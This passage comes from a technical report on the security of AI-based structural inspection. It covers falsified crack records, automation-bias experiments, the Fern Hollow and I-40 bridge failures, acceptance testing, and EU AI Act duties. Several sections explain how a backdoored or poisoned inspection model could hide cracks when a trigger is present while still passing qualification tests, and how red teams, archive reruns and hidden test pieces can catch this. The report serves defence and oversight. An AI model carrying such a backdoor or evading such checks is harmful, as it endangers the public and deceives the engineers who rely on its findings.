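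An examiner who has the original model can test the record by running the model on the stored photograph again. If the developers have frozen the model, as at Ringhals, the same photograph should produce the same score. If the record gives weld G a score of 0.46 but a new run gives 0.66, somebody has changed the score, the photograph or the software, and the stored hashes can narrow down which. A matching score doesn't prove that the record is genuine, because an intruder could have replaced the photograph and run the model on the replacement. The examiner therefore also has to check the photograph's hash against a copy that the intruder could not reach.

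This test is harder with a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier may update or withdraw the model within a few years, while a bridge stays in service for decades. Many such models also give slightly different text each time. An owner who can't keep the model should at least keep all its inputs and outputs. The archive format also needs to last. iTeh Standards' *ASTM E3267-21* describes a separate standard for the long-term storage of inspection data, which is meant to keep files readable after the equipment and software that made them are obsolete.

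## What does a false record do to later safety decisions?

A false inspection record can make a part that will fail in four years seem safe for 28 years. Engineers use recorded findings to set condition ratings, load limits, repair budgets and the date of the next inspection, so one wrong entry can distort decisions for decades. A repeat inspection helps only if it does not have the same fault as the first. Reviewers catch some false results, but experiments suggest they catch fewer once a machine has given them the wrong answer.

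### How four years become 28

Suppose a crack measures 2 millimetres when inspectors find it, 4 millimetres two years later and 6 millimetres two years after that. The part will fail when the crack reaches 10 millimetres. Because of tampering, the record gives the three lengths as 2, 2.5 and 3 millimetres. If growth follows a straight line, an engineer calculates

time left = (length at failure − latest length) ÷ growth per year

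| | True | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Year 2 | 4 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Year 4 | 6 mm | 3 mm |
| Growth per year | 1 mm | 0.25 mm |
| Growth left before failure | 4 mm | 7 mm |
| Time left | 4 years | 28 years |

The latest recorded length is only 3 millimetres too short, but the estimate is seven times too long because the false lengths make the crack look both further from failure and slower to grow.

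If the owner plans the next inspection for halfway through the time left before the part fails, it would be due in two years using the true figures but in 14 years using the false ones, ten years after the part has failed. The actual danger may be greater, because fatigue cracks usually grow faster as they get longer.

The recorded lengths rise so smoothly that a plausibility check would not flag them, and one accurate measurement would not immediately correct the estimate. At year 6, an inspector with a reliable instrument would measure 8 millimetres. An engineer who compared this with the recorded 3 millimetres would calculate growth of 2.5 millimetres a year and expect failure in under ten months, although the part has two years left. That error is on the safe side, but the engineer might instead decide that a crack cannot grow so fast and discard the only accurate reading since year 0.

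### Wrong entries at the Fern Hollow Bridge

On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park while carrying a bus and four other vehicles. Two people were seriously injured, and nobody died. The case involved no AI, and the FBI found no evidence of an intentional act. *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), the NTSB's official accident investigation, found that clogged drains had let water run down the bridge's steel legs until corrosion destroyed a plate near the foot of one leg.

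The main cause was the city's failure to make repairs that inspectors had repeatedly recommended since 2007. They had reported holes in the legs since at least 2005. But several wrong entries in the records made the bridge look safer than it was, and so made the repairs look less urgent.

| What the records and calculations assumed | What investigators found | Effect on later decisions |
|---|---|---|
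| The asphalt was 3 inches thick | It was nearly twice as thick | Engineers underestimated the bridge's own weight |
| Cross-bracing steadied the legs | Only cables did | Engineers overestimated the legs' strength |
| Steel loss was spread over the whole leg | Holes had weakened particular places | The calculation left out local failure |
| The legs were not "fracture-critical" | Failure of one could bring down the bridge | The legs did not always get a close inspection, and repairs got a lower priority |
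| The superstructure rated 4, "poor", on a scale from 0 to 9 | It deserved a 3 or a 2 | The bridge escaped closer monitoring |

The first three errors affected the load rating, a calculation of how much weight a bridge can safely carry. In 2014 that rating led to a posted limit of 26 tons per vehicle. With all three errors corrected, the limit would have been below 3 tons, and eCFR's *Inspection procedures*, the federal rules for bridge inspection, require an owner to close a bridge that weak. The bus that fell weighed about 22 tons, which was within the posted limit.

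The missing "fracture-critical" label affected the repair schedule. Inspectors gave the holes in the legs a priority code that allowed 24 months for repairs, but state guidance listed holes in a fracture-critical girder as an example of the most urgent code, which allows seven days. The state's tracking system reported only on the two most urgent codes, so a repair with a lower code could stay undone without appearing in any report. Because the city did eventually carry out the most urgent repairs, the NTSB concluded that the correct label would probably have prompted action.

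Inspectors had also measured the remaining steel without first cleaning off the rust, which made the steel seem thicker than it was. The NTSB thought accurate measurements alone would probably not have changed the city's response, since the city was already ignoring reports of holes. A correct load rating, however, would have required closing the bridge.

The condition rating also determined whether an independent engineer reviewed the inspectors' work. At the time, the state required this review only for bridges rated 3 or worse. The bridge should have been rated 3, but it was mistakenly rated 4 and so was not reviewed. An attacker could avoid a review in the same way by raising a rating from 3 to 4.

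Federal rules now give a bridge owner three months to recalculate a load rating after identifying a change that warrants it, and 30 days to post a new limit if the result calls for one. If a false record hides the change from the owner, neither period begins.

Budgets also depend on these findings. Local spending on inspecting, maintaining and repairing Pittsburgh's bridges totaled $1.199 million over the four years from 2018 to 2021. After the collapse, it reached $1.267 million in a single year.

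### Why more inspections may not help

Repeated inspections of the Fern Hollow Bridge gave little protection against an error in the plans that guided them. Inspectors examined the bridge 14 times between 2005 and 2021. Some reports listed the legs as fracture-critical, but none of the plans for which parts needed a close look included the legs. The engineer who signed the 2016 plan and five years of inspection reports thought the legs were only under compression and therefore not fracture-critical.

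The arithmetic explains why. Suppose three inspections each find 90% of a certain kind of defect, and a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. The chance that all three miss a particular defect is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose all three inspections use the same compromised model, which has an 80% chance of failing at this location. A trigger near the weld that hides the crack at the first inspection also hides it at the second and third, so the probability that all three miss the crack is about 0.8.

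More generally, let q be the chance of a shared failure, p the chance that an inspection finds the defect when there is no shared failure, and n the number of inspections. The chance of missing the defect every time is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

With q = 0.8, p = 0.9 and n = 3, this is 0.8002. With 100 inspections it is still 0.8, because extra inspections shrink only the second term. A single independent inspection that finds 90% of such defects would cut the total to about 0.08, so one ultrasonic test by another team would reduce it far more than any number of new runs of the same model.

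Even if q, the chance of a shared failure, is only 1%, the chance of three misses is about 0.011, eleven times the figure for independent inspections. Before multiplying three small miss rates, an owner should check what the inspections have in common, such as a model, a training set, a camera or a list of places to look.

Human inspections can share a fault too. According to Arkansas Online, one inspector missed a crack in the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. A 2019 drone photograph published with Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* shows the crack. In May 2021 an engineering firm's workers noticed it during a separate inspection, as ENR's *Drone Inspections* reported, and officials immediately closed the bridge.

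If the inspector had an independent 90% chance of finding the crack at each inspection, the chance of four misses in a row would be one in 10,000. The four misses much more likely shared a cause, such as a habit of looking elsewhere. Arkansas has since stopped assigning the same inspector to consecutive inspections of its heaviest bridges.

### Would a reviewer notice?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In an inspection, a reviewer might accept an automated rating of "sound" even though the crack is visible in the photograph. The closest experiments come from radiology and airport security, where people also search X-ray images for rare, important things.

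In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then three times with results that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these results wrong, including four that labelled cancers as normal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story. The other five missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it.

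They therefore still caught at least two-thirds of the cancers that the program had called normal. But each condition had only 20 readings (five people, four cancers), so the exact percentages are uncertain. They missed the fewest cancers when the program drew a box around suspicious areas in the images it called abnormal, but that condition always came last, so practice may have helped.

The program also called eight healthy patients abnormal. Radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan for these patients 51.4% of the time without AI and at least 80.5% of the time with it. The figure was highest, at 86.0%, when they saw no boxes and believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to contradict a machine when there is a record of the disagreement. This is a problem for inspection because a later examiner needs that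 record.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

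Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so the gap overstates how much the wrong ones hurt. The opening run of correct answers is still relevant to security, because a model with a backdoor would also build trust by answering correctly at first.

In a test with simulated bags, professional airport screeners also missed most of the bombs that a detection aid left unmarked. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 98 screeners with an aid that marked 75% of the bombs. The unmarked bombs were hidden in electronic devices, so screeners would probably have missed some of them without the aid too.

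A false alarm in one place can also cause a person to miss a real threat in another. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), screeners searched images of bags for bombs, guns and knives with an aid that detected only explosives. The researchers analysed results from 99 of the 112 participants. For one group, the aid's errors all occurred on images containing a gun or knife, where it marked a harmless area of the bag instead of the weapon. This group missed more knives.

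An attacker might therefore hide a crack from a reviewer by making the model mark a rust stain beside it. Something similar can happen without automation. In 1982, an ultrasonic test of the Memphis bridge found a minor defect in a weld but missed two much larger ones a few inches away, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022). The weld later fractured. The search may have ended with the first discovery, but that is only a guess because nobody has explained why the test missed the larger defects.

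### When people do catch the error

Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. Participants had given their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway. They also often rejected correct advice. But the experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice, not whether they overlook something a machine has failed to mention, such as a hidden crack.

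The radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured both the benefit and the harm of AI advice. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. Based on these figures, people would do better on average with the AI even if it were wrong most of the time. But this average is little reassurance against an attacker, who can make the model wrong about the weld where an error matters most.

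The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of the nine that did, five used paid online participants with no stake in the answer, and the three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. Working inspectors may therefore do better than the participants in the studies with the most alarming results. However, the mammography readers and airport screeners were professionals too, and some of them made many errors.

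### How many pictures can one person check?

A reviewer can find cracks only in the pictures they look at, even if they would recognise every crack. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, argues that human review is a real safeguard only if its capacity is stated as a number and compared with the volume of output it must cover. The statement "An inspector reviews the results" does not meet that standard because it gives neither figure.

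Suppose a drone survey produces 10,000 photographs and the model flags 3%, or 300. A reviewer needs 30 seconds for each photograph and follows the European rule for airport screeners, which requires a ten-minute break after about 20 minutes of reading. The reviewer can read 480 photographs in six hours, which leaves time for the 300 flagged ones and 180 of the other 9,700. If the model has wrongly passed a photograph of a cracked weld, a random check of 180 has less than a 2% chance of including it.

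An attacker could use up even that small amount of spare review time by making the model flag more photographs. If it flagged 5% instead of 3%, the reviewer would have 500 to check and time for only 480. Nobody would look at the photographs the model had passed, but the record would still truthfully state that a person had reviewed flagged images.

Effort matters as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. For a bridge inspector, disagreeing with the model may mean closing a lane and climbing up with a probe.

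Reinspection by supervisors can show whether inspections are generally good, but it is unlikely to find one false record in time. Pennsylvania's independent teams reinspect about 220 of the state's 30,000 to 32,000 bridges a year, so a randomly chosen bridge would wait about 140 years on average. A federal review covering 2022 looked at just 19 load ratings in the state and found that seven were inaccurate, used invalid assumptions or had serious gaps in their documentation.

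### False alarms do harm too

Closing a structure is the cautious response to a reported defect, but it can be very expensive. The Memphis bridge was shut for 83 days, from 11 May to 2 August 2021, and its repair cost $10 million, according to Tudor (2022) in *National Roadshow Series*. *Bridge crack study concluded*, in The Evening Times, reported the state trucking association's estimate that the closure cost its industry $2.4 million a day. That would be about $200 million over the whole closure, although the association had an interest in giving a high figure.

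This closure was justified because the fracture was real. But at the same daily cost, a convincing false report that took engineers a week to disprove would cost truckers nearly $17 million. El-Khatib and Madani warn that falsely high vibration readings from a nuclear plant's turbine could force an unnecessary emergency shutdown, though they describe this as a possible attack, not one that has happened.

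Needless repairs can also leave real defects in place. Suppose an owner has 50 reported cracks, of which only five are real, and money for 20 repairs. If the owner can't tell from the records which cracks are real, the repairs will on average fix two real cracks and leave three. Testing each weld before repairing it would avoid this, but the tests cost money and take inspectors' time.

Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* tested airport screeners with aids of differing quality. When an aid raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms for targets that were hard to see. When fewer than half of the alarms are true, the study recommends clear instructions on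 how to respond.

Most inspection alarms could easily fall below that level, because real defects are rare. In the 2022 airport experiment, the aid raised a false alarm on 9% of images without explosives, but bombs appeared in only 4.2% of all images, so about one alarm in four was true. Screeners ignored many alarms when the electronics stayed inside the bags. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag for a further search instead of letting the screener dismiss the alarm on screen. An inspection owner could likewise test every flagged weld with a probe if false alarms were few enough to make this affordable.

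### What can still prevent a failure?

A structure with enough spare strength can survive a false record, because the record does not weaken the steel. Calculations after the Fern Hollow collapse showed that legs free of corrosion could have carried all legal traffic even with 6 inches of asphalt, so the mistake about the asphalt's thickness would not have brought down a sound bridge. But corrosion had used up that spare strength, and the corroded leg could not carry legal loads with either 3 or 6 inches.

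The margin has to be physical. In the earlier example, a rule to repair any crack longer than 5 millimetres would not help, because the recorded length is only 3 millimetres when the true length is 6. Thicker steel that failed at a crack length of 15 millimetres instead of 10 would give the owner five more years at the same rate of growth, whatever the record contained.

A fixed limit on the time between inspections also works, because it does not depend on the estimate. If somebody has to inspect the part every 24 months, the next visit comes at year 6, when the crack is 8 millimetres long and the part has not yet failed. An inspection every four years would come at year 8, just as the part fails. The visit helps only if the inspector uses a method that can reveal the crack and does not depend on the compromised model.

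Redundancy means that other parts can take the load when one fails, which gives people time to notice the broken part. Owners need to know which parts lack redundancy, and the Fern Hollow plans were wrong about this. Owners should therefore confirm the list of critical parts from the design and the structure itself, rather than copy it from the last inspection.

People outside the inspection system sometimes notice damage too. In December 2018, a Pittsburgh resident posted a photograph of a rusted-through brace on the Fern Hollow Bridge, and by the resident's account the brace was gone within a couple of weeks. The photograph may only have sped up its removal, since inspectors had given the brace the most urgent repair code three months earlier. The brace was also easy to see from the park, unlike a crack inside a weld.

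## How can an operator test and protect the system?

Before putting an inspection system into service, an operator can measure fairly precisely how well it finds ordinary defects. Testing for sabotage is harder, because a saboteur can choose a situation that the test doesn't cover. Operators therefore have to keep checking the system while it is in use, and they need a plan for what to do if they learn that its results may be false.

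### Passing 29 trials in a row

Aircraft engineers have a simple acceptance test. They make 29 parts with a crack of the size that matters and accept the inspection only if it finds all 29. If its true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of passing would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

or less than 5%. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, which is why the number is 29. Engineers call the result "90/95", meaning at least 90% detection, shown with 95% confidence. NASA requires it for inspections of fracture-critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft, according to Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*.

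AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate cracks, also lists larger tests that allow a few misses. The two right-hand columns below come from the same kind of calculation.

| Cracks in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% system passes | Chance that a 98% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |
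| 103 | 5 | 4.8% | 98% |

The short test rejects nearly half of the systems that find 98% of cracks, so suppliers will want a second attempt. A system that misses one of the 29 cracks can still qualify by finding all of another 17. But if the owner always allows this, the chance that a system that finds only 90% of cracks will pass rises to 7.2%. The owner should set the number of cracks and attempts in advance.

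The test also needs sound parts because, as Koshti and colleagues point out, a system that reports a flaw everywhere would detect every flaw. Their examples use a limit of 1% false alarms. An operator who simply counts false alarms would need to test 299 sound parts without one to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit.

Elen and colleagues tested a commercial model on ultrasonic data from pipe welds. It found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three. This implies that it found 37 out of 40, which is not enough to show a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. Only 44% of its alarms were real flaws. They also trained a research model on a steel plate with saw cuts and tested it on a pipe with fatigue cracks. The research model labelled all 480 images "no flaw". Its accuracy was still 73% because 352 of the images had no flaw, so an owner who asked only for accuracy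 would not have learned that the model missed every crack.

### Why a backdoored model can pass

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) writes guidance for the nuclear industry. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) recommends freezing the model, giving it a version number, and testing it blind on data it has never processed. The test should include especially difficult flaws, possibly types that were scarce in the training data. ENIQ wants models qualified in every role, even when they only screen data that a person analyses separately, because their output might still influence that person. The guidance remains part of ENIQ's current method, the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026).

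ENIQ expects the performance measured in the test to continue unaltered in real inspections. That is reasonable for a clean model that nobody can change, but not for one with a backdoor. Suppose a backdoored model finds 98% of cracks normally and 10% when a trigger is present. If no test piece carries the trigger, the model passes the 29-crack test 56% of the time, the same rate as a clean model that finds 98% of cracks. With 103 cracks, both pass 98% of the time. Adding more test pieces without the trigger therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

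Testers can change the surroundings of known cracks, for example by adding tape, chalk marks or stray light, and check whether the model's finding changes. This catches only triggers that somebody thought to try. Tools that search a model for backdoors can also help, within the limits described earlier.

ENIQ also suggests watching the false-alarm rate as an early warning, because a model that receives unfamiliar data has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw. This should help detect accidental changes, such as a new type of paint. But an attack that hides defects may not add false alarms, and raising the detection threshold removes some. An unexplained fall in alarms therefore deserves as much attention as a rise.

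The owner must also test the exact file that will run in service. Developers often shrink a model to fit a small computer, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite research in which shrinking a model triggers hidden behaviour. Such a model could pass every test at the supplier's office and fail only after conversion for a drone or smart camera.

### Adding an attacker to the test plan

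A security test needs a "red team", people who try to defeat the system. Nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The voluntary principles recommend regular red-team tests and testing new AI systems away from live equipment first.

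The red team testing an inspection model should know how the model and its defences work and should use the owner's own images. Even a model with adversarial training needs this test, because defences often do worse against attacks designed for them. The team should report the share of cracked welds that the attack gets past the working threshold. The 29-trial rule for sampling cracks doesn't apply here, because it requires a fair sample, and 29 failed attacks are not a fair sample of what a better attacker might try.

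After every software update, the owner needs to check the system again by running archived data through it. A frozen model should reproduce its old scores, but a new model will give some different results, which people have to review. For *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, Elen ran the same weld data through the April and July 2025 versions of a supplier's model. Unlike the older version, the newer one found every flaw, but it also raised more false alarms.

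If an update reclassifies a known crack as "sound", someone should find out why before the new version goes into use. The archived findings need independent confirmation, because two versions may agree only because they make the same mistake. The developers also have to keep this archive out of the training data, or the new model may have memorised the answers.

An operator can use hidden test pieces to check the system during ordinary work. Someone outside the inspection team adds items with known defects without telling the inspectors or the supplier. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

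Suppose an owner hides 20 cracked pieces a month in a system that normally finds 95% of them, and investigates if it misses four or more. A healthy system would miss that many by chance in 1.6% of months. If somebody raised the threshold enough to cut detection to 60%, the owner would have a 98% chance of noticing in the first month. The test would not detect a backdoor with its trigger beside weld G, because the hidden pieces don't carry the trigger.

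The test pieces have to change often, or tampered software could recognise them. Digital test pieces, made by copying a crack's signal into a scan of sound metal, cost less than real ones, but they don't test the sensor because they enter the system after it. The owner also needs a sealed list of the test pieces, so that no test crack ends up in a real weld's history or repair budget.

### How many results should someone check again?

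Re-inspecting a random sample by a different method can reveal false records even when nobody knows how they became false. If a share f of the "sound" results is false and inspectors recheck n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f).

| Share of "sound" results that are false | Results to recheck |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
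| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row repeats the acceptance test. The table assumes that the second method never misses a crack. If it finds only 90% of them, the number of checks needed when 1% of results are false rises from 299 to 332. A small archive needs fewer checks, so if five results out of 500 are false, 225 checks are enough.

Sampling can miss serious failures because real cracks are rare. If one weld in 200 is cracked, a model that misses every crack gives false results for only 0.5% of welds. A sample of 299 welds would have a 78% chance of exposing this failure, and a 95% chance would require 598. If one weld in 10,000 has a falsified record, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it.

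Owners should use a second inspection method to recheck every weld whose failure could bring down the structure, if they can afford it, and a sample of the rest. Somebody independent should draw the sample after the inspectors have submitted their records, so that nobody knows in advance which results will be checked. If the original inspection used photographs, the second method could be an ultrasonic probe.

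### Who can change what?

CISA recommends that industrial equipment push its data out to an AI system that has no standing connection back. An attacker who broke into the computer running the model then couldn't use it to reach the camera. This matters most for old cameras that will never receive a security fix. This setup does not stop a false picture or finding from entering the record.

Suppliers often want a permanent connection for support. CISA advises owners to ask whether the product can run on their own premises without one. It also recommends that contracts let the owner switch off AI features and that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

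An inspector should be able to enter a finding but not change the threshold. A developer may propose a new model, but somebody else should install it after checking the test results and the file's signature. The written inspection procedure must name the model version and threshold that the software uses. ENIQ (2026) has added a section on version control to its guidance on such procedures.

A second approver gives little protection if both approvers work for a company that needs the part to pass, as was the case at the firm that made the Mississippi flanges. The second approver should therefore be someone whose pay does not depend on the result and who can look at the raw data.

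Approvers also need to understand the model. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people. But ASNT's *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm* says the certification schemes for inspectors were not designed with AI tools in mind.

El-Khatib and Madani warn that overly strict validation can delay security updates, which would leave a frozen model on a vulnerable computer. One way to avoid this is to update the computer, leave the model file unchanged, and rerun the archived data. If every score matches the original, the update has probably not affected the inspection.

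The system also needs a safe response when checks give conflicting results. If the model classifies weld G as sound but a probe finds a crack, the software should record "not cleared" until a qualified person resolves the conflict. CISA recommends that operators set in advance the performance level below which they will return to methods without AI. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", so an AI-written report should never be able to clear a weld by itself.

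This fallback works only if people can still do the work manually. CISA warns that operators may lose manual skills, and suggests training them to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. Since an attacker might deliberately make the AI output disagree with these checks, a disagreement should lead to a prompt inspection rather than automatically close the bridge.

### Evidence and cost

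| Measure | What supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test with known cracks | Statistics, use in aerospace, and trials of models on test welds | At least 29 cracked pieces for each crack size, plus sound ones |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | Laboratory experiments, mostly on benchmark photographs | Specialists with full access to the model |
| Running archived data again | A comparison of two model versions on weld data | A protected archive, and time to review changed results |
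| Hidden test pieces | Statistics for widespread failures; judgement about how realistic the pieces are | New pieces and extra inspection time |
| Random re-inspection | Statistics, if the sample is truly random | A second method and access to the structure |
| Separate networks and limited rights | Expert judgement | Slower support and updates |
| Return to human inspection | Expert judgement | Enough analysts who stay in practice |

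The last two rows rest on judgement because the joint principles draw on the experience of agencies and companies and include no measurements of how well their advice works. The advice is still worth considering because many of the intrusions described earlier require network access or permission to change a file, and removing that access should prevent them.

Physical test pieces can be expensive. According to a report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, test blocks for nuclear plants cost more than those in other industries, and their scarcity limited the data in two research programmes. Koshti and colleagues developed a method that works with as few as ten flaws by using the strength of each signal instead of counting finds and misses. The signal must grow with the size of the flaw, which an anomaly score may not do, since a short, strange-looking crack can score higher than a long,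 ordinary one.

Re-inspection can cost far more. Connecticut expected to pay roughly $14,000 a bridge for it after the arrest of one inspector. At that rate, re-inspecting a sample of 299 bridges would cost over $4 million. Checking a weld while a crew is already on the bridge would be much cheaper.

ENIQ (2025) recommends matching the effort to the inspection's role and the risk if the part fails, both in nuclear plants and elsewhere. By that reasoning, a model that inspects reactor lids justifies most of the measures in the table, while one that sorts shaver parts may need only a few. Savings from faster inspections can fund some of these measures, and EPRI describes the time saved on reactor lids as dramatic. If the checks would cost more than the model saves, the owner should consider keeping the old method.

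### After a suspected compromise

If an owner discovers that somebody has replaced the inspection model, the first step is to stop the system from clearing anything as safe. Staff should copy the suspect model, settings and logs before restoring a trusted version, because the restoration may destroy this evidence. They should also warn the supplier, since other customers may be running the same file.

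CISA tells owners to add AI systems to their incident plans and to maintain a "known good state" they can return to. It does not explain how to decide which old inspection results to trust. The approach below is based on how the attacks work and has not been tested.

| What the intruder changed | Results in doubt | How to narrow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Scores between the proper setting and the false one | Apply the proper threshold to the stored scores |
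| Stored findings | Every record the intruder could edit | Compare the records with hashes kept elsewhere |
| Model | Every result from that version | Run a trusted model on the stored pictures |
| Training data | Every result from every model trained on it | Retrain without the suspect data and compare |
| Camera | Every picture from that camera | Compare with another sensor, or inspect again |

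Once a problem is found, every result since the last proof that the system was sound is in doubt. If the operator notices the problem six months after the last successful run of archived data, six months of results are suspect. Monthly runs would have cut that to about one month. If the supplier delivered the model with a backdoor, all results since installation are suspect, because the archived data would have given matching scores throughout.

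Staff should mark the doubtful records without deleting them, and then rank the structures. ENIQ (2025) defines risk by combining the likelihood of failure with its consequence. With invented figures for four welds, where harm runs from 1 to 100, the ranking might look like this:

| Weld | Chance of a hidden serious crack | Harm if it fails | Risk (chance × harm) | Days to inspect | Risk removed per day |
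|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld G, on a bridge with no backup girder | 2% | 100 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Weld on a bridge with spare girders | 4% | 20 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Buried pipeline weld | 3% | 60 | 1.8 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Handrail weld | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A single team can minimize the total of risk multiplied by waiting time by following the last column from top to bottom. The handrail comes last, even though it is the most likely to be cracked. The pipeline weld carries the second-highest risk but comes third because it takes six days to dig up and test. The operator should therefore consider lowering the pressure in the pipe while the weld waits to be tested.

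A rough rule for restricting use starts from the last measurement that people still trust:

time left = (length at failure − last trusted length) ÷ fastest plausible growth per year

In the earlier example, a part fails when its crack reaches 10 millimetres. Suppose the last trusted figure is 4 millimetres, from year 2, and the crack could grow by up to 2 millimetres a year. It might then reach 10 millimetres at year 5. If the owner discovers the tampering at year 4, there is a year left to inspect the part again. If growth of 3 millimetres a year is plausible, the crack might already have reached 10 millimetres, and the owner should restrict or stop use at once.

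When the last trusted inspection found no crack, the engineer should still base the calculation on a crack that the inspection could have missed. Aircraft engineers rate an inspection by the crack size it can find 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, and the engineer can use that as the starting size. If inspectors can't reach the part before the time runs out, the owner can lower the weight limit, speed or pressure, or close the structure. Closing everything at once could do more damage than the attack, as the cost of the Memphis closure suggests, and it may be what an extortionist wants.

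Before returning to service, the system has to pass a new acceptance test with pieces the intruder could not have seen. The doubtful records must stay out of training data until another inspection has confirmed them.

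## What do laws and standards require?

EU law explicitly requires some AI systems to be protected against poisoning and evasion, but the requirement does not apply before December 2027 and may not cover software that assesses a bridge's condition. US rules for bridges, pipelines and nuclear plants mostly govern the inspector, the record or the computer network, and contain little about the AI model.

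### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies many of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires a high-risk system to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance.

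Where appropriate, the protection must cover data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. For weld G, these attacks could involve cracked welds labelled "sound" in the training set, a downloaded encoder with a backdoor, and an altered photograph. Recital 76 of the Act adds that attackers may exploit the underlying computer systems, so a supplier must also consider the file that holds the threshold.

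Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum level of resistance to attack, so it doesn't establish whether PatchGuard's AUROC of 71% under attack is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the article's legal terms to machine-learning research.

The words "unauthorised third parties" matter more for inspection. An inspector who files the same X-ray film twice is allowed to file films, and an engineer who raises the threshold may be allowed to change it, so Article 15 does not clearly cover either of them. Yet all the prosecutions described earlier concerned insiders.

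Other articles address some of the remaining risks. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires its user to keep the logs for at least six months, and for as long as suits the system's purpose. Six months is too short for a bridge that inspectors visit every two years, so its owner should base the period on the system's purpose. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias, though experiments suggest that awareness alone may not prevent it.

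### New dates and a long grace period

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities.

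The amendment also clarifies that if a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A crack-detection model first sold in November 2027 could therefore go into service on another bridge in 2035 without meeting Article 15.

This gives suppliers a reason to leave old models unchanged. Freezing a model, as nuclear inspection guidance recommends, would also keep it under the exception. Public authorities, which own many bridges, get less time. Older high-risk systems they use must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

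### Does the Act reach a crack in a bridge?

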